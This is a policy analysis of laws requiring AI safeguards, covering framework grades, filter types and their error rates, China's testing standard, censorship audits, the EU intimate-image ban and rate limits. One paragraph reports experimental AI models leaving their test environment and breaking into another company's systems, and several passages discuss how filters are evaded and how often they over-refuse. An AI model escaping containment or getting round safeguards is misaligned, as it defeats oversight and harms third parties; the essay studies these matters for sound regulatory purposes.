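A law that holds a company to its own plan works only if the plan contains commitments specific enough to break. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 0% meant a framework did not mention the subject, and 100% meant exemplary treatment. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

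For deployment safeguards, which include filters and the monitoring of use, companies scored poorly on what matters most to an inspector. No company scored above 40% for its safeguards overall, or above 10% for measurable thresholds, such as a commitment that attacks designed to get round the safeguards will succeed less than 1% of the time. OpenAI scored highest, at 75%, for describing its aims in words, because it set separate targets for resisting attacks, monitoring use and restricting access to vetted users. Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" but did not define "moderate".

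No framework showed that the safeguards would meet the company's own threshold. Only OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, described any process for outsiders to verify the safeguards, and both made it optional.

These grades measure documents, so a company with strong safeguards but little documentation would score badly. They also involve judgement, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write G42's framework. Anthropic has replaced the policy the graders read, and the graders did not score the separate framework it wrote for SB 53. Still, a law based on plans enforces published commitments. The benchmark was deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

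Fining developers for breaking their own promises may make those promises vaguer. A developer that promises to keep attackers' success rate to 1% is in breach at 2%, but if it promises only "appropriate" safeguards, a breach is hard to prove at any rate. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability. A legislator can reduce the incentive to be vague by prescribing what the plan must contain, including the numbers, which moves the law part of the way towards a performance standard.

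### The case for requiring an imperfect safeguard

The argument for a mandate has four premises: the harm falls largely on outsiders, reducing it even partially is worthwhile, the cost is modest, and the required safeguard does not displace a better one. If all four hold, occasional failure is no reason to leave a safeguard optional.

The premise about outsiders depends on whom each kind of error hurts. False alarms hurt a company directly, because annoyed customers leave. Misses hurt it only if the people harmed are its customers, sue it successfully or damage its reputation. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* describes how, in July 2026, experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion affected Hugging Face, although the test was OpenAI's. The premise is weaker for a coding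 agent that deletes its own user's work, since that user chose the product and can switch to another.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Reason he would rather see companies "competing on safety". That only works if customers can tell which products are safer, and the published frameworks give them almost no figures to compare. Competition can also lower standards. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded both let the company judge its safeguards partly by what its rivals did. Anthropic wrote in its framework that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. A common legal minimum removes that reason for lowering safeguards, at least among the companies the law can reach.

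### When riskier behaviour cancels the benefit

People who feel protected may take more risks, which threatens the premise that a partial reduction is worth having. Economists call this risk compensation. Total harm is the number of risky uses multiplied by the average harm per use. If a safeguard cuts harm per use by a share *r*, total harm returns to its old level when

rise in risky use = *r* ÷ (1 − *r*)

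If a safeguard cuts harm per use by 40%, risky use would have to rise by about 67% (0.4 ÷ 0.6) to offset the benefit. If risky use rises by only 20%, total harm still falls by 28%, to 72% of what it was (1.2 × 0.6).

| Cut in harm per use | Rise in risky use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 150% |
| 90% | 900% |

If a safeguard leads people to use AI more, only that extra use counts against it. AI use is growing quickly anyway, so harm can rise even in a year when the safeguard worked as intended.

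Evidence from road safety is mixed. Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat-belt laws in 2003 and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives a rough idea of how large the effect might be in AI. Over a session, the share of dangerous commands getting past the testers rose from about 83% to 95%. If a new filter made human reviewers careless to the same degree, about 14% more harm would get past them, far below the 67% increase needed to cancel the benefit of a filter that stopped 40% of it. The experiment did not directly test whether a filter makes reviewers careless, and users might also give the agent more dangerous work.

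The objection is stronger when people overestimate a safeguard, because they adjust their behaviour to the protection they expect, but the break-even point depends on how well the safeguard works. Suppose users expect a safeguard to cut the harm from each risky use by 40%, and they raise their risky use by 30%. If the cut is real, total harm falls by 22%. If the true cut is only 10%, total harm rises by 17%. Government approval could make such overconfidence more likely, so a mandate should come with published error rates, measured on cases that resemble real use.

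A weak filter does little to stop an attacker who can keep trying. If it blocks 40% of attempts, the attacker needs an average of 1.67 attempts per success instead of 1, and the extra attempts may take seconds. A weak filter is therefore much easier to justify against accidents and casual misuse than against persistent attackers, unless the law also limits the number of attempts.

### What it costs, and for whom

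Whether the burden is modest depends on the safeguard. The pair of learned filters described earlier needed more computing but barely increased refusals. A law that required a stack like Alotaibi and Ahmed's, which refused most harmless test prompts, could make a product nearly useless even though every layer complied with the law. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, warn that overly strict rules could make language models refuse complex or sensitive topics, making them less useful for teaching and research.

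Federal courts have blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws were so broad that they could suppress protected speech such as parody. A law requiring chatbots to filter their answers could face the same challenge in the United States. A cap on requests per minute, or a required check before an agent deletes files, probably carries less of this risk because neither regulates the content of speech.

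Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small companies. A $1 million compliance programme takes 10% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $10 million, but 0.2% at one that brings in $500 million. Larger companies may also have better access to the officials who write the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller AI laboratories were unhappy about unpublished federal rules, in a week when the leading companies were meeting officials at the White House.

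New York answers the objection by reserving its heaviest duties for developers above the revenue threshold. That protects small developers but does not help people harmed by their systems. Scaling the duties to a system's danger would be fairer to the people it could harm, though harder to administer than a revenue test.

Thierer also objects that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so a mandate could put American developers at a disadvantage. He compares AI with commercial drones and blames years of approvals for America's weak drone industry. The comparison is a stronger argument against requiring permission before launch than against requiring a filter. The RAISE Act covers models that operate in New York wherever their developer is based, but it would be very hard to enforce against a foreign developer whose model people download and run themselves.

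### A floor that becomes a ceiling

Thierer's best-known objection is that regulation will create a "lowest common denominator" that companies meet without going further, leaving "a sort of false baseline of safety". This risk is real when the law requires a specific device. A company that has installed the required filter can cite the law when asked why it did nothing more, and its lawyers may advise against any extra measure that would look like an admission that the filter was inadequate.

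A legal minimum would make the public less safe only if companies that already do more than it requires, or are about to, cut back because of it. The developers' frameworks show little sign of a high voluntary standard that a mandate would lower, since no developer stated a substantial measurable threshold for its safeguards. The objection that a mandate would lower standards is stronger against a minimum set below what the best companies already do in practice, though outsiders can't easily see what they do.

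A mandate can also displace better measures, because operators tolerate only so many false alarms. If customers will accept interruptions to 5% of harmless requests and a compulsory word list already interrupts 4%, a better filter can interrupt only another 1%. The word list may add no protection if existing safeguards already catch the same cases.

A law can also outlast the technology it names. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandated transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The EU's experience supports this concern, since the AI Act became law in 2024 and its high-risk duties will first apply more than three years later. A 2024 rule requiring a particular keyword filter would by then make companies maintain a tool that few engineers would choose.

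Legislators can limit this problem by requiring a function, such as checking an agent's irreversible actions before they run, and letting a regulator update the test without a new statute. A company could then replace a word list with something better and still get legal credit. Publishing the test results would give companies a reason to exceed the minimum, because customers could compare them. Such a rule needs a regulator with the staff and access to run the tests. New York has made a start with a research centre at Binghamton University, which, according to The Paypers, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review the frameworks that companies submit.

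## Filters on requests and answers

Legislators who want to require filters can copy several precedents. American schools that take certain federal subsidies have had to filter the web since the early 2000s. China sets pass marks for chatbots. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned image generators that lack adequate safeguards against making sexual images of real people without their consent. These rules differ a lot in what they specify, and the filters used to meet them identify what to block in different ways.

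### How each filter decides

A keyword list is the simplest filter. The software converts the text to a standard form, for example by making it all lowercase, and looks for each entry on the list. If it finds one, it blocks the request or sends it to another check. If the software matches the letters anywhere in the text, it will find "sex" in "Essex". Matching only whole words avoids this problem but misses any plural or compound that isn't on the list.

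A pattern rule matches text with a certain format rather than a fixed word. A rule against leaking payment cards might look for 16 digits in a row and then run a checksum using the last digit, which card issuers calculate from the others. One in ten random 16-digit numbers passes, so this step removes about 90% of the false alarms from numbers such as order numbers, without missing any valid 16-digit card.

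Hash matching compares an image with a catalogue of images that investigators have already identified as illegal. The catalogue holds short codes, so a service can use it without storing the images. In a basic version, the software shrinks a picture to 8 by 8 grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives a code of 64 ones and zeros. It reports a match if two codes differ in fewer than a set number of positions, such as six. Resizing or compressing a picture changes only a few positions, so the software recognizes most copies. A higher threshold would catch more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. Hash matching can stop someone from uploading a known abuse image for editing, but it can't recognize a picture an AI system has just made, because no catalogue contains it yet.

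A location block applies the rule for the user's apparent country, whatever the content. The service finds the country by looking up the user's internet address in a table that assigns addresses to countries. The address shows where a connection joins the internet, which may not be where the user is. An employee in Paris whose company routes its traffic through New York will appear to be in the United States.

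A learned classifier turns the text or image into numbers and uses a trained model to calculate a score from them. People choose the score above which the system blocks the content, but training determines how the model calculates scores.

| Filter | Cost | What an inspector can read | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Little computing, constant upkeep | Every entry | Misses new wording, blocks innocent uses of a listed word |
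| Pattern rule | Little computing, skilled authors | Every rule | Misses whatever falls outside the pattern |
| Hash match | Little computing, a shared catalogue | The threshold and the result for any given image | Misses new images |
| Location block | Very little | The address table and the rule | Puts some users in the wrong country |
| Learned classifier | Much more computing | The threshold and test results | Errs in ways that are hard to predict |

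Yang's written patterns missed only slightly more harmful actions than a language-model judge that costs much more to run, but they missed over half on subjects they weren't written to cover. A written filter is therefore a reasonable choice for material that people can list in advance, such as card numbers or known images, but a poor one for harms that depend on meaning.

### China's pass marks

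China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets numerical criteria for filtering, which most laws leave out. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English.

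The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", ranging from inciting subversion of state power to terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard therefore serves political censorship as well as safety, and some of what it treats as harmful would be lawful speech in many other countries. Its method of setting and testing thresholds could serve other aims.

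A provider preparing for a safety assessment builds one keyword library and three banks of test questions.

| Material | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each "core values" risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions to test what the model generates | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
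| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of those 17 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each listed subject | Monthly |

Testers then draw samples from the question banks and apply three pass marks.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content contains none of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each |
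| Model refuses what it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Model answers what it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The cap on refusing harmless questions is the most useful part of the Chinese standard for other legislators, because it stops a provider from passing the test by blocking everything near a forbidden subject. The harmless questions cover the subjects a cautious provider would be most likely to block, including China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", along with gender and health.

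However, the 90% mark measures the model without its output filter, because the standard defines model-generated content as what comes directly from the model, before any other processing. The refusal tests also refer to the model. The standard does require providers to use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type. For models that run on a phone or other device, it also requires output checks with tools such as keyword libraries. It sets no error rate for either check. To apply these marks to outer safeguards, a legislator would have to specify that testers run the whole service with its filters on.

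The "T" in GB/T marks the standard as recommended, and ignoring a recommended standard carries no penalty in itself. The filing procedure makes it binding. China's legally binding Interim Measures on generative AI require public services that could shape opinion or mobilize people to undergo a safety assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to its introduction, the standard is mainly for those same services and supports filing, testing and evaluation. A provider therefore can't lawfully open such a service to the public without the acceptance of officials who assess it against the standard.

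Officials used this power in July 2023, ordering sites to close for offering generative AI without meeting the legal requirements, according to reports cited in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026). By 2024 there were 188 approved providers. It is less clear how strictly officials apply each number. The 90% mark is in the main text, but the keyword library size and the 95% and 5% marks are in an appendix labelled as reference material. In its introduction to the translation, CSET also questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how often they replace their models.

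### Why most blocked requests are harmless

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a filter blocks can be harmless, as with Claude Code's classifier, even if the filter meets strict accuracy standards. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

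harmful share of blocked requests = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

The filter blocks about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. If it blocked 5% of harmless requests, the Chinese standard's maximum, only 0.19% of blocked requests would be harmful. This estimate is pessimistic because the standard measures the 5% on sensitive subjects, and everyday requests should cause fewer false alarms.

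False alarms matter most when a block has further consequences for the user. The Chinese standard requires providers to announce a rule for suspending users who enter forbidden material repeatedly or too often in one day, but lets them set the threshold. If a provider suspended anyone with three blocked requests in a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would lock out about 1.4% of innocent users who send 50 requests a day on any given day, assuming errors were random. In practice they aren't, so a historian or a nurse who works on a listed subject would trigger the filter repeatedly, while most people would never notice it.

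A second check on the blocked requests greatly reduces wrongful blocks. Suppose it also catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first filter's. It would then confirm the block on about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the final blocks would be correct, but five more harmful requests would get through. The second check would process only about 1% of the traffic, which makes it practical to use a classifier that needs more computation. In practice, the two filters' errors would overlap and the gain would be smaller.

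### What audits of Chinese chatbots found

When a chatbot doesn't answer, an outsider can't easily tell whether a filter blocked the request or the model declined it. Ablove and colleagues found a way to distinguish the two. The model writes a trained refusal as ordinary text, while a filter outside the model leaves traces such as an error code or an answer that breaks off.

The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions likely to trigger censorship, then put them in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they asked each version five times on five chatbots, recording the web page and the data sent between the browser and the service. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen sent error codes when a filter acted. For Baidu's chatbot and ByteDance's Doubao, the researchers had to infer a block from signs such as a notice suggesting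 a change of subject, so those counts are less certain.

| Chatbot | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

These are the shares of the 80 questions that an outer filter blocked in at least one of five attempts. They are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions likely to provoke a block. Still, the shares vary strikingly for five companies under the same law. Doubao may have relied more on its model's training, whose effects the researchers deliberately excluded.

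In one case, the researchers asked Qwen who leads China. The model generated the answer "Xi Jinping", but the filter replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. That looks like a false alarm even by Chinese rules, since under the later standard, providers should answer every question that isn't obviously extreme or an attempt to obtain illegal content.

The input filters were very consistent. Qwen's blocked 33 of the 240 question versions, and it blocked each of them all five times. The output filters were less consistent. They blocked the answer to a question in 349 cases, but only 29 of these recurred in all five attempts. The difference makes sense because an input filter checks the same question every time, while an output filter checks a new answer, which may or may not include a forbidden word. An inspector can therefore get a fair picture of an input filter by asking each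 question once, but not of an output filter.

Output filters also acted late. The chatbots sent their answers in pieces as the model wrote them, and users of some services briefly saw text before the filter removed it. A provider can prevent this by holding back the answer until the filter has checked all of it, but users then wait longer.

Other studies examined refusals trained into the models themselves. *R1dacted* (2025) studied these refusals in DeepSeek's R1 and tested the same 10,030 prompts on QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the company behind Qwen. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13. In the audit by Ablove and colleagues, Alibaba's chatbot blocked 62 of the 240 question versions. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differed, but it suggests that Alibaba relied mainly on its outer filter, while DeepSeek used both a filter and trained refusals.

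*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's final answers with the reasoning that preceded them. On nearly all of the 99 most frequently censored topics, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than the answer did. The paper presents this as evidence of suppression inside the model. Reasoning is often longer than the answer, which could explain some of the difference.

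Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models and found that the Chinese ones were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about another country. The models refused requests for help organizing collective action more often than requests for criticism, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government. The experiment could not determine whether refusals came from outer filters or from training. The difference matters to a regulator because a filter covers only the provider's own service, while a refusal trained into the weights remains in every copy of the model.

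### The EU ban on AI-made intimate images

The European Union has taken almost the opposite approach to China's, with a broad duty and no pass mark. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus law that also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It also bans those that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

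Providers can break the ban in two ways. One is to offer a system intended to make such material. The other is to offer a general system for which such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it. The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards:

- cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse
- safe prompt design, prompt guardrails, and filters or other controls on outputs
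- restrictions on use, detection of abuse, and a procedure for acting on reports

Cleaning data and training the model to refuse both work inside the model, so the law doesn't strictly require an outer filter. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing the material, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways. The provider must also correct its safeguards when it observes or learns of misuse. This performance standard has no numerical threshold, so it can rise as technology improves, but a provider can't be sure in advance that it has done enough. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the Commission was taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

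The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*, members of the European Parliament had pressed for it since late 2025, when Grok was producing undressed images of real people. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays reporting by Politico, mentions a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. That picture would probably still be legal, because the ban's preamble excludes partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A filter for this law has to distinguish a bikini from nudity, a realistic picture from a cartoon and an identifiable person from an invented one.

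Written filters are badly suited to that. A keyword list can block requests to undress someone, but it can't detect whether an uploaded photograph shows a real person. Hash matching finds only images already in a catalogue. Blocking photo editing by location throughout the EU would work on most users, but it would also remove harmless uses. Judging the finished image requires a learned classifier, and even a perfect one couldn't determine whether the person shown had consented. The regulation therefore expects systems intended to make such images with consent to have a reliable way to collect and prove it.

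Enforcing the law against sites that ignore it is a bigger problem than the accuracy of filters. On the day the ban began to apply, nine of the EU's ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities meant to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short for a fair test, but people who run sites for making these images have no interest in filtering them, so regulators have to cut off their customers instead. The Commission began that day by asking Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks.

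### Web filters in American schools and libraries

Web filters are a much older example of legally required filtering. NetFamilyNews' *Calibrated Internet filtering* (2002) explained that US law required filters at schools receiving "E-rate" money, a federal subsidy for internet access. A similar requirement for libraries was then before the Supreme Court. InternetNews' *Study* reported that 73% of public schools and 43% of libraries used filters.

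That year the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organization now called KFF, and researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the leading filters. They ran the filters at three levels of strictness on pornographic sites and on sites with health information. Caroline Richardson and her colleagues reported the average results in the medical journal *JAMA*.

| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
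|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

KFF's *See No Evil* (2002) concluded that web filters could block pornography without seriously impeding access to health information, if they were not set to their most restrictive levels. Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest reduced the share of pornography the filters missed from 13% to 9%, but multiplied the share of health sites they wrongly blocked by 17.

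Only one of the 20 school districts and library systems surveyed for the study chose the loosest setting. The law required a filter but set no limit on false alarms, so administrators had more reason to block too much than too little. A parent who finds a child looking at pornography will complain, while a student who can't open a page about diabetes will probably just try another page. A cap on false alarms like China's would have ruled out the strictest setting.

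A looser setting is the best-supported remedy, but it didn't solve the whole problem. HealthDay's *Net Filters Block Some Health Topics* (2002) reported that filters remained much more likely to block sites about condoms and homosexuality than other health sites, however loose the setting. In the *JAMA* results, the loosest setting had an average false-alarm rate of 1.4%, but it blocked about 10% of the sites found with some searches on these topics. The average can therefore understate how often filters block sites for the people who most need the information.

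Website owners usually didn't know that a filter was blocking them. Woznicki (2002), in *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information*, reported Richardson's suggestion that filter companies set up a shared site where anyone could check whether their products blocked a medical page. N2H2, one of the companies, said it already offered this for its own filter. When the Supreme Court upheld the library requirement in 2003, it relied partly on librarians' ability to unblock a site for an adult who asked. Unblocking on request helps only people who notice that something is missing and are willing to ask for it, and many readers looking for sexual health information would rather not ask. The Kaiser test didn't measure how well either remedy worked.

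### Other common failures and their remedies

Rewording defeats keyword lists because a list contains only the words its compilers thought of. The usual remedy is to check the answer as well as the question, since a harmful answer tends to contain recognizable material however the user phrased the request. The Chinese audit gives this some support. Baidu's chatbot blocked almost nothing at input, but its output filter stopped answers to 82 of the 240 question versions. Output filters are inconsistent, though, so a user who asks again may get an answer. Learned classifiers handle new phrasing better than keyword lists, but experts given enough time have still found ways past the best ones. How often a system refuses plainly worded requests is also a poor guide to how well it resists circumvention, since Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models were not the hardest to get around.

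Filters that lack context raise false alarms on material that merely mentions a forbidden subject. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight models from Chinese providers on purely financial questions and recorded 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts (0.08%). Most were triggered by the names of Chinese leaders in the documents supplied with the questions. Another trigger was an annual report by the clothing company Ralph Lauren, which mentioned business disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Such refusals are rare, but an analyst who gets no answer about a clothing company would have little chance of guessing why. Whether a filter acted also depended on how the researchers accessed the model, so results from one access route may not apply to another.

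Web search can cause the same trouble by adding text that the user never wrote. Excluding questions blocked at the start, DeepSeek's chatbot answered 88% of the audit's questions when it skipped the search and 22% when it completed one, though some of that gap may arise because it searched on the more sensitive questions. The remedy is a second check that considers the whole passage. The best evidence for it comes from Claude Code, whose slower second stage removed most false alarms but also let more harmful actions through. Such a check therefore suits subjects where a miss does limited damage.

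Filters block both too much and too little in languages they handle less well. Qwen's outer filter blocked 30% of the audit's questions when they were asked in Simplified Chinese and 20% when they were asked in English. At the input stage, Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but largely different ones in English, which suggests that the companies kept separate lists for the two languages. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that models from Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Some of those refusals were not censorship, because the study also counted answers in which a model said it didn't know the person.

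Testing every language separately would at least reveal such gaps. The Chinese standard requires its question banks to cover each language the service supports, but it doesn't require the same of the keyword library. The audit took place eight months before the standard took effect, so its figures can't show whether the requirement helps.

Stale lists miss slang, products and kinds of attack that have appeared since the last update. China addresses this by requiring companies to update their keywords at least weekly. The audit suggests that companies were already following changes in language, since four of the five chatbots blocked a question about a well-known euphemism for the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Yang's rule layer improved when it gained new patterns, which is some direct evidence that updates reduce a list's own misses. A filter on a phone is harder to keep current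 because it can receive new entries only when the phone is online.

Lists can also keep entries that no longer serve a purpose. A name that was sensitive during one week's news can block harmless questions for years. The Chinese standard sets a minimum size for the keyword library and a minimum update frequency, but it doesn't mention removing words. A regulator could require an expiry date for each entry, so that someone has to justify keeping it.

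## Limits on speed, volume and time of use

A filter that misses a harmful request once will often miss it again, so an attacker or a faulty agent can repeat the same harm until somebody notices. A rate limit caps the number of actions they can take before then. Anyone can check that maximum with simple arithmetic, but the limit does not control how harmful each action is. Two recent laws, in California and China, also try to limit the time people spend with companion chatbots, mostly by requiring reminders that users can dismiss.

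### The token bucket

Network engineers control data traffic with a method called the token bucket, which works equally well for an AI agent's actions. The bucket holds at most *B* tokens. Software adds tokens at a steady rate of *r* a minute and discards any that don't fit. Each action uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the software refuses the next action or delays it until another token is added.

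Unused tokens accumulate, which allows short bursts. If *B* is 50 and *r* is 10, an agent that has been idle can take 50 actions at once and then 10 a minute. Stockbrokers put similar limits on orders from automated trading programs. A government could also order such a limit to slow an AI system before stopping it.

The guarantee comes from counting tokens. At the start of any period the bucket holds at most *B*, and over the next *t* minutes the software adds at most *r* × *t*. Since every action uses a token,

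actions in *t* minutes ≤ *B* + *r* × *t*

Even an attacker with complete control of the model can't exceed the limit, as long as every action passes through the bucket and the attacker can't change the bucket's settings.

The same formula limits the damage an agent can do before anyone stops it. Suppose the operator needs *T* minutes to notice a fault and halt the agent, and each action does at most *h* of harm. Then

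harm before the agent stops ≤ *h* × (*B* + *r* × *T*)

With *B* = 50, *r* = 10 and 30 minutes to detect and stop the fault, the agent can take at most 50 + 10 × 30 = 350 actions. If each action is a payment of no more than €200, the operator can lose at most €70,000. This maximum depends heavily on how quickly somebody notices the fault.

| Time to detect and stop | Most actions possible (*B* = 50, *r* = 10 a minute) |
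|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100 |
| 30 minutes | 350 |
| 8 hours | 4,850 |
| 3 days | 43,250 |

An operator can also set the limits from the loss it could tolerate. If that loss is €20,000 and each payment is €200, the agent can make at most 100 payments before someone stops it. If detecting a fault takes 30 minutes, *B* = 40 and *r* = 2 would keep the agent within that number.

A legal cap of "100 emails an hour" on an agent could allow more than 100 emails in an hour, depending on how it is implemented. A bucket with capacity *B* = 100 and refill rate *r* = 100 an hour allows 200 emails in the first hour. A counter that resets on the hour allows 100 emails at 9:59 and another 100 at 10:00. Large services run on many servers, and if five servers each keep their own bucket, the real limit is five times the stated one. A legislator who wants a firm cap should therefore specify the maximum over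 a stated period, across the whole service.

### What to count

AI companies already sell accounts with caps on the number of requests to a model. One request can produce several commands, and a single command can send an email to 10,000 people. A cap on requests may therefore be a poor guide to the possible harm, and operators can count other things.

| Limit per | Example | How someone might get round it |
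|---|---|---|
| Account | 10 actions a minute | Open more accounts |
| Verified person | One allowance shared by all of a person's accounts | Borrow or steal an identity |
| Tool | 20 uses of the delete command an hour | Use another tool that can also delete |
| Effect | €5,000 in payments a day | Cause harm that the operator doesn't measure |

Limits on effects are the most useful for containing damage, because they apply whichever account or tool the agent uses. A token bucket needs only a small change to enforce them. In computer networks, a token often stands for one byte, so a large data packet uses more tokens than a small one. An operator could let one token stand for one euro, so that a €300 payment uses 300 tokens, or require one token for each recipient of a message. However, the operator has to know the size of the effect before the action runs, which is easy for a payment but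 hard for a command that changes a shared database.

All of these limits apply equally to harmful and harmless actions. Suppose a faulty agent tries to send 5,000 invoices in half an hour, and a tenth of them are wrong. The limit in the example lets 350 through, of which about 35 are wrong if the errors are spread evenly. It stops 93% of the invoices, whether wrong or correct. A rate limit misses every harmful action below its threshold and produces a false alarm each time it stops a harmless action above it.

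A limit still makes a filter more effective against someone who keeps trying. In the earlier example, an attacker needed about 1,000 attempts on average to get past three independent layers. Those attempts take about an hour and a half at 10 a minute after an initial burst of 50. If the operator instead suspends an account for the rest of the day once 10 of its requests have been refused, they take around 100 days from one account. Because the filter determines which requests are refused, its false alarms also count towards the suspension of innocent users.

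### Required interruptions for companion chatbots

Companion chatbots imitate a friend, partner or relative over many conversations. The main concern is how long and how intensely people use them. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI.

California approved its law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), in October 2025. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations, which might include some general-purpose chatbots. It excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants.

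An operator may run a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must require the chatbot to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them that the chatbot is AI and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. At least every three hours of continuing conversation, it must remind the minor that the chatbot is AI and suggest a break.

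According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required the chatbot to tell all users every three hours that it is artificial. The enacted law requires this only for users the operator knows are minors, and it doesn't require operators to find out who is a minor. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that what an operator "knows" may depend on what information it collects. An operator that never asks for a user's age could therefore have fewer duties than one that does.

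China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that simulate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not to customer service, work assistants or study aids. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

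Article 18 requires providers to remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents this as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but City-Yuwa's translation puts the two-hour rule in a separate sentence without that condition, and Just Security also reads it as applying to everyone. When users show signs of dependence, providers must also give them a prominent notice that the content comes from AI.

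| | California's SB 243 | China's rules on human-like AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | Every three hours, for known minors | Every two hours of continuous use, for everyone |
| Limit on time | None | Providers must offer one in a mode for minors, but the rules set no number of hours |
| User at risk of suicide | Referral to a crisis service | Help from the provider, which must also contact a guardian or emergency contact |
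| Reporting | Yearly from July 2027 | Safety assessment at launch and at certain sizes, such as a million registered users |
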